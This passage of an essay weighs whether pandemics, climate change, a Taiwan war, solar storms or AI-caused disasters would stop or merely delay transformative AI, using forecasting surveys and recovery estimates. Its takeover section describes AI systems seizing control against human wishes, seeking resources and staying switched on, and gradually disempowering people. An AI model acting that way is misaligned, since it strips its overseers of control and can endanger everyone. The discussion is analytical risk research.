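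Disease leaves machines intact, but people have to run them. If power station workers, lorry drivers and farmers died or stayed at home out of fear, cities could lose electricity and food. The Byzantine state survived the sixth-century plague but lost so many taxpayers that it struggled to pay its army.

A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would probably delay AI without stopping it. Knowledge, data centres and most specialists would survive, and a shortage of workers would make robots more valuable. A pandemic that killed half of humanity could stop AI for a long time, since chipmaking relies on small groups of experts spread across many companies.

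### Climate change

Climate change works more slowly, mostly by making other failures more likely. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two thirds of the world's food energy. Heat and drought could ruin harvests in several major growing regions in the same year. Governments might then ban food exports, as some did during the price rises of 2007 and 2008. Hunger, migration and disputes over water could lead to wars.

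Kemp points out that the climate is now warming about ten times as fast as it did before the Great Permian Dying, which wiped out 80 to 90% of life on Earth. But the total warming then was much larger than the 2.8°C or so that the UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment projected for this century under current policies.

Estimates of the economic damage from such warming range from a few per cent of world output to a large fraction of it. If the damage made incomes in 2100 20% lower than they would otherwise be, an economy that would have grown by 2% a year would reach its sevenfold rise about 11 years late. That would be a delay rather than a collapse, though the loss would be enormous and would fall hardest on poor, hot countries.

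Climate change alone would therefore mostly harm people and slow AI somewhat. It could stop AI only by setting off something worse, such as a nuclear war, or by passing a tipping point that made the damage far greater than economists expect. A country whose institutions had already weakened as Kemp describes would be at greater risk.

### Chips and electricity

AI depends on a few places that a war or disaster could shut down. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and it buys essential parts from a few suppliers, such as the German optics company Zeiss.

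A war over Taiwan could halt most production of new AI chips overnight. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, two thirds of the share lost in the Great Depression. Data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, but those chips would wear out and could not train ever larger models. TSMC took from 2021 to late 2024 to build its first Arizona factory and start large-scale production there, even with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available to help. Replacing the whole industry without them would take much longer.

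This would delay the change by several years, perhaps a decade. The loss of chips could meet one part of the test for collapse, but power stations, farms and most of humanity would survive. The war would cause a collapse only if it became nuclear.

No single fault can black out the world, because electricity grids are regional. A severe solar storm is the most likely event to damage several at once, because it induces currents in long power lines that can ruin large transformers. Manufacturers build these to order, and buyers may wait two to four years. Lloyd's of London estimated in 2013 that an extreme storm could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years. Water pumps, petrol stations and refrigerators would stop too. People in the affected regions would suffer badly, but other countries could continue to develop AI and supply replacement equipment.

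### How AI could bring a collapse about

AI can add to several of these dangers, most immediately through cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Similar help could let attackers strike power, payment and hospital systems in many places at once.

Software usually recovers quickly, though. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights, but most were working again within days. An attacker would try to prevent a quick recovery, and could do lasting harm by damaging physical equipment. Even so, most cyberattacks would harm people or delay AI by weeks. An attack on nuclear warning systems would be far more dangerous, because it could make a government believe an enemy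 had fired its missiles.

AI could also help people make weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The tests did not show that it would, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But if AI supplied some of the missing expertise, more people could attempt an attack. As with any pandemic, whether a resulting one stopped AI or only delayed it would depend on how many people it killed.

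Mass unemployment could weaken a society from within. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". The paper argues that governments would need measures such as a wealth tax and a basic income to limit inequality and keep up demand. In Kemp's theory, a society is in danger when the majority become poorer and there are too many ambitious people for the available positions. Graduates whose expected careers had vanished would add to both groups.

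American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, roughly twice the level in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and the country did not collapse. But Germany's slump helped bring Hitler to power, and so contributed to a world war. Unemployment alone would harm people without stopping AI, since AI would be doing the work. Unrest might lead a government to ban AI, which would count as a setback.

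War may be the worst of these dangers, because AI leaves people less time to think. Drones that choose their own targets react faster than drones with a human operator, and an enemy can't disable them by jamming the radio link. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that armies have a strong incentive to remove people from the decision, despite a general political understanding that humans should have the last word. If two nuclear powers did this, a false alarm or a clash between drones could escalate into war before either leader understood what was happening, and that war could stop the development of AI.

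### When AI takes over and the factories keep running

All the routes to collapse described so far would both harm people and set back technology. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control against human wishes, but research and industry would continue, perhaps faster than before.

Growiec and Prettner give an economic and a technical reason to expect this once AI can do every valuable task better than people. Companies that keep slow human managers in charge would lose to companies that don't, so people would hand over decisions one at a time. And an AI with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and stayed switched on, so a capable AI might seek both, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile. Once people were no longer needed, output could grow as fast as computing hardware, at 20 to 30% a year.

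People's fate would depend on the AI's goals. If these closely matched human interests, people could be immensely rich without being in charge. If not, the AI might kill everyone, either immediately or years later after gaining some new ability. Growiec and Prettner treat the loss of control as irreversible in either case.

People could also lose power gradually, without a moment of takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, even if every AI does what its owner asks. In an interview with The Great Simplification, Kemp described a similar future in which a small elite rules through mass surveillance, data and killer robots. He calls it the "Silicon Goliath"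 and treats it as an alternative to self-termination.

Economic charts represent these outcomes badly. O'Neill and colleagues plot world GDP per person to 2050 under five AI futures: modest growth, widespread adoption, two versions of human-level AI, and human extinction. Plotting extinction alongside a growth boom usefully shows how far apart serious forecasts are. But GDP per person has no meaning when there are no people, and the chart can't show whether machines would keep producing.

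Extinction by AI can reasonably be called a collapse. A society consists of people, and if they are all dead, it has ended more completely than Rome did. Kemp calls extinction the most extreme form of collapse. Output matters only because of what it does for somebody, so factories that keep running on a planet with no people are worth no more than ruins. Someone who had forecast that AI would transform society could hardly cite those factories as evidence of having been right.

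The opposite case is that the exception is meant to excuse the forecast if a disaster stops the change, and a takeover would not stop it. Kemp's definition of extinction requires both population and energy use to fall to zero, but in a takeover energy use would soar. A takeover also would not meet the last measure in the test for collapse, because the world could still make chips, electricity and better AI. Losing all power over the future would change human life more than any event in the twentieth century did, and the death of everyone would change it even more.

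The second argument is better for judging this forecast, as long as readers remember that the forecast could come true and the outcome still be bad. Whether it comes true depends on whether advanced industry continues.

| Outcome | What happens to technology | What happens to people | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI with benign goals | Advances | Rich but not in control | Forecast comes true |
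| Gradual disempowerment | Advances | Lose influence, and perhaps income | Forecast comes true in a bad form |
| AI kills everyone and runs industry itself | Advances | Die | Forecast comes true in its worst form |
| AI causes a war or pandemic that ends industry | Stops | Most or all die | Collapse |

Neither label refutes the original claim, but the choice matters when forecasters add up probabilities. If they count extinction by AI as a collapse, they need to exclude it from the probability that AI changes society more than the twentieth century did, to avoid counting it twice.

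## How likely a collapse is, and whether society would recover

Forecasters have rarely estimated the chance of societal collapse. They usually estimate the chance that a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, that humans die out, or that humanity permanently loses its potential. A collapse that lasts a generation and stops the world from making AI differs from all of these.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a very strict definition of collapse in its follow-up study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. World output had to stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, so a collapse that took 10,000 years to recover from would not have counted.

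### What forecasters have estimated

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in groups, and those who persuaded others earned money. They typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). A "catastrophe" meant at least 10% of the world's people dying within five years, as one of the organisers explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

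The experts' median estimate was more than twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe, and six times theirs for extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, so their answers probably reflected their general outlook as well as the evidence about each danger.

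In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential. The term leaves out a collapse from which people recover, but includes a permanent AI takeover in which industry keeps growing. Ord's nuclear estimate is low partly because there was no known mechanism by which a war with current weapons would cause human extinction, so the low estimate doesn't mean that nuclear war is unlikely. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed, but gave no new numbers. The original estimates were meant to show only "the right order of magnitude", a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

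In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how the risk of catastrophe depends on AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it at least matches the best people. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts thought an AI-related catastrophe this century was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. They considered smaller disasters, which would be setbacks at most, far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

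Some widely quoted figures are personal judgements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from current models low, but added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar estimates, including Hinton's. It also gives Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction or collapse.

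| Who | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Any catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 1 in 10 |
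| Ord, 2020 | The same from pandemics | 100 years | 1 in 30 |
| Ord, 2020 | The same from nuclear war or climate change | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | By 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Such a catastrophe from any cause | By 2100 | 15% |
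| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | Not stated | 10–20% |

The figures for catastrophe are the closest match to the working test for collapse, but a collapse is probably less likely than a catastrophe. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would meet the test's threshold for depth, but the world might recover within 25 years or keep making advanced chips throughout, and then the disaster would not count as a collapse. Some AI catastrophes might also leave machines running industry. The figures omit collapses in which income halves for a long time without mass death, but these seem less likely than a deadly disaster followed by recovery.

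### Why the numbers are weak

No global collapse has ever happened, so nobody can count how often one occurs. Laplace's rule of succession is a textbook formula for such cases. If something has not happened in *n* years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The formula gives a 0.7% chance of a collapse in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 if we start counting when farming began, about 10,000 years ago. If we start in 1945, when nuclear weapons first appeared, the chance is 47%. We can't use the formula to determine which starting date is right.

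The historical record of fallen states is also inconclusive. If the risk were the same every year, a state with the average lifespan in Kemp's database, 326 years, would have a 20% chance of ending by 2100. For the largest empires, which lasted 155 years on average, the chance would be 38%. But most of those states ended without a societal collapse, and none covered the whole world. The record could also understate the danger, because countries now depend more on each other.

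The choice of respondents also affects the results. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a more extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the 89 respondents gave a median 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. This result is weak evidence about AI, because people worried about extinction are more likely to attend such a talk.

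Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million. Specialists who had already thought about the question were probably less affected, but the difference is large enough to justify caution about such estimates.

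Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Experts forecast AI progress better, giving an average chance of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, while superforecasters gave it 9.7%. But participants with better short-term records were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

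In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that numbers such as Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a fair criticism of their precision, but the lack of data makes an estimate of 0.1% just as hard to defend. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would make the same probability a much bolder forecast.

### Combining the forecasts

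Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI changes society more than the twentieth century did if there is no collapse, and a 10% chance of a collapse that prevents the change. The overall chance of the larger change is then:

0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54%

The other 46% is a 10% chance of collapse plus a 36% chance that society survives but changes less. Someone who believes that only collapse can keep the change smaller would have to raise the 60% to nearly 100%.

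The multiplication is correct if the 60% describes futures without a collapse. It is misleading when people estimate the two numbers separately, because rapid AI progress could raise both. The table uses invented numbers for two kinds of future.

| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger change, if there is no collapse | 30% | 90% | 58.3% |
| Collapse | 5% | 15% | 10% |
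| Larger change, overall | 28.5% | 76.5% | 52.5% |
| Smaller change without collapse | 66.5% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

Averaging 30% and 90% gives 60%, which again leads to 54%. The correct figure is 52.5%, because more of the collapses happen in futures where AI would have brought the larger change. The error is small here, but it grows when new evidence arrives. If progress turned out to be rapid, a forecaster who raised the 60% to 90% but left the chance of collapse at 10% would get 81% instead of 76.5%, and would understate the chance of collapse by a third.

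A deliberate slowdown would lower both chances. In the table, moving from rapid to slow progress cuts the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points and the chance of the larger change by 48 percentage points. More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

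The institute's panel has also estimated how large AI's effects will be, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale. The scale's "technology of the century" level includes electricity, the next level includes agriculture, and the top one includes the rise of humans. In April and May 2026, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would reach one of the top two levels by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Electricity was only one cause of the twentieth century's changes, so a change larger than the whole century's probably belongs in those top two levels. But we shouldn't multiply this 35% by the chance of avoiding collapse, because the experts were not told to assume that society survives, and their answers may already allow for a collapse. Some may even have counted a disaster caused by AI as a very large effect.

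### Recovery after plague and war

The Black Death left Europe's fields, tools and buildings intact. Survivors could give up the poorest land and farm the best, which helped raise their incomes. England's population did not return to its earlier size until the seventeenth century. A society can therefore stay much smaller for centuries without becoming poorer or less skilled.

However, a medieval village could work with half its people, while a chip factory that lost half its engineers might have to close, and so might its suppliers.

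Germany and Japan lost buildings as well as people in the Second World War, yet recovered in about a decade. Most of their skilled workers had survived, and German industry had kept more of its machinery than the ruined cities suggested. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) gives Hiroshima as an example of resilience. A tram line was running again within three days of the atomic bomb, and the city regained its population in about a decade.

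Both countries also received food, money and machinery from the United States. After a collapse that affected half the world, fewer countries could help, and they would have more places to rebuild. These recoveries are good evidence that skilled people can replace buildings quickly, but weak evidence about how society would recover if every rich country were in ruins.

### Rebuilding industry

A collapse would probably leave enough people to start again. Even a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez considered extinction in the decades after a collapse unlikely, but called the study a first step.

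Rodriguez also estimated how long survivors would take to industrialize again if they fell back to hunting and gathering. Humanity first took about 10,000 years to get from farming to industry. Rodriguez guessed that surviving books, tools and customs would make the second attempt 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take roughly 100 to 3,700 years. If the first Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident, the estimate rises to 1,000 to 33,000 years. Rodriguez has since warned that parts of this work are probably wrong, and now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because of the risk of extreme climate change.

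The best argument for a fast recovery is that survivors would know what was possible and have examples to copy. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and a nuclear war would not destroy them all. People have also improvised with scrap. Prisoners in the Second World War built radios using razor blades and pencil lead, and civilians in the Bosnian War made generators from car parts.

A surviving example is not always enough to recover a lost skill. Europeans largely lost the Roman skill of making concrete for more than a thousand years, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. Books would help, but surgeons and machinists learn much of what they know by practicing under someone experienced. If a generation died before training successors, people would have to relearn those skills by trial and error.

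After a collapse, fuel would be harder to find than it was in the eighteenth century. Miners have removed much of the coal that people could reach with simple tools, particularly in Britain. MacAskill gives this as a reason to leave some of the remaining coal in the ground. Large deposits near the surface still exist in Wyoming and Australia, among other places, but survivors elsewhere would have to trade for that coal. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, rivers can drive generators, and scrap steel would reduce the need to smelt ore. Expensive energy would probably slow a new industrial revolution but not prevent it.

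Advanced chips would be much harder to make than iron or electricity. They require extremely pure materials, hundreds of precise steps, and machines with parts from thousands of suppliers. Engineers took about 70 years to get from the first transistor, in 1947, to the machines that print the finest patterns on today's chips. Survivors could avoid many of their mistakes, but a small population might not have enough specialists or customers to support the industry. Survivors could start with older chip designs, which are easier to make but would run AI more slowly and at greater cost.

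Some AI might survive the collapse. Many people keep copies of AI models on their own computers, and survivors with electricity could use them to learn how to make fertiliser or repair a pump. This would help most in the first years, before the computers wore out.

### When a collapse becomes a delay

A collapse would delay the larger change rather than prevent it if society recovered with enough time left before the forecast's deadline. Suppose the deadline is 2126, a century from now, and American income per person grows by 2% a year until a collapse in 2040, then falls and eventually regains its 2040 level. The table shows how fast income would have to grow after regaining that level to complete the sevenfold rise by 2126.

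| Years to regain the 2040 level | Growth needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.8% a year |
| 50 | 4.8% a year |
| 75 | 16.7% a year |
| 86 or more | Too late |

If recovery took 25 years, growth afterward would have to be only moderately faster than in the twentieth century, but if it took 75 years, growth would have to approach explosive rates. Recovering the ability to make AI matters as well as recovering income, because a country could regain its old standard of living with older technology and still be unable to produce advanced chips.

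A fall all the way to hunting and gathering would prevent the change from happening by 2126, even if recovery took only 100 years, the shortest time in Rodriguez's range. But it might only delay the change until, say, 2200 or 2500. If some countries instead kept their power stations, universities and older chip factories, they might recover in time for the change to happen by 2126.
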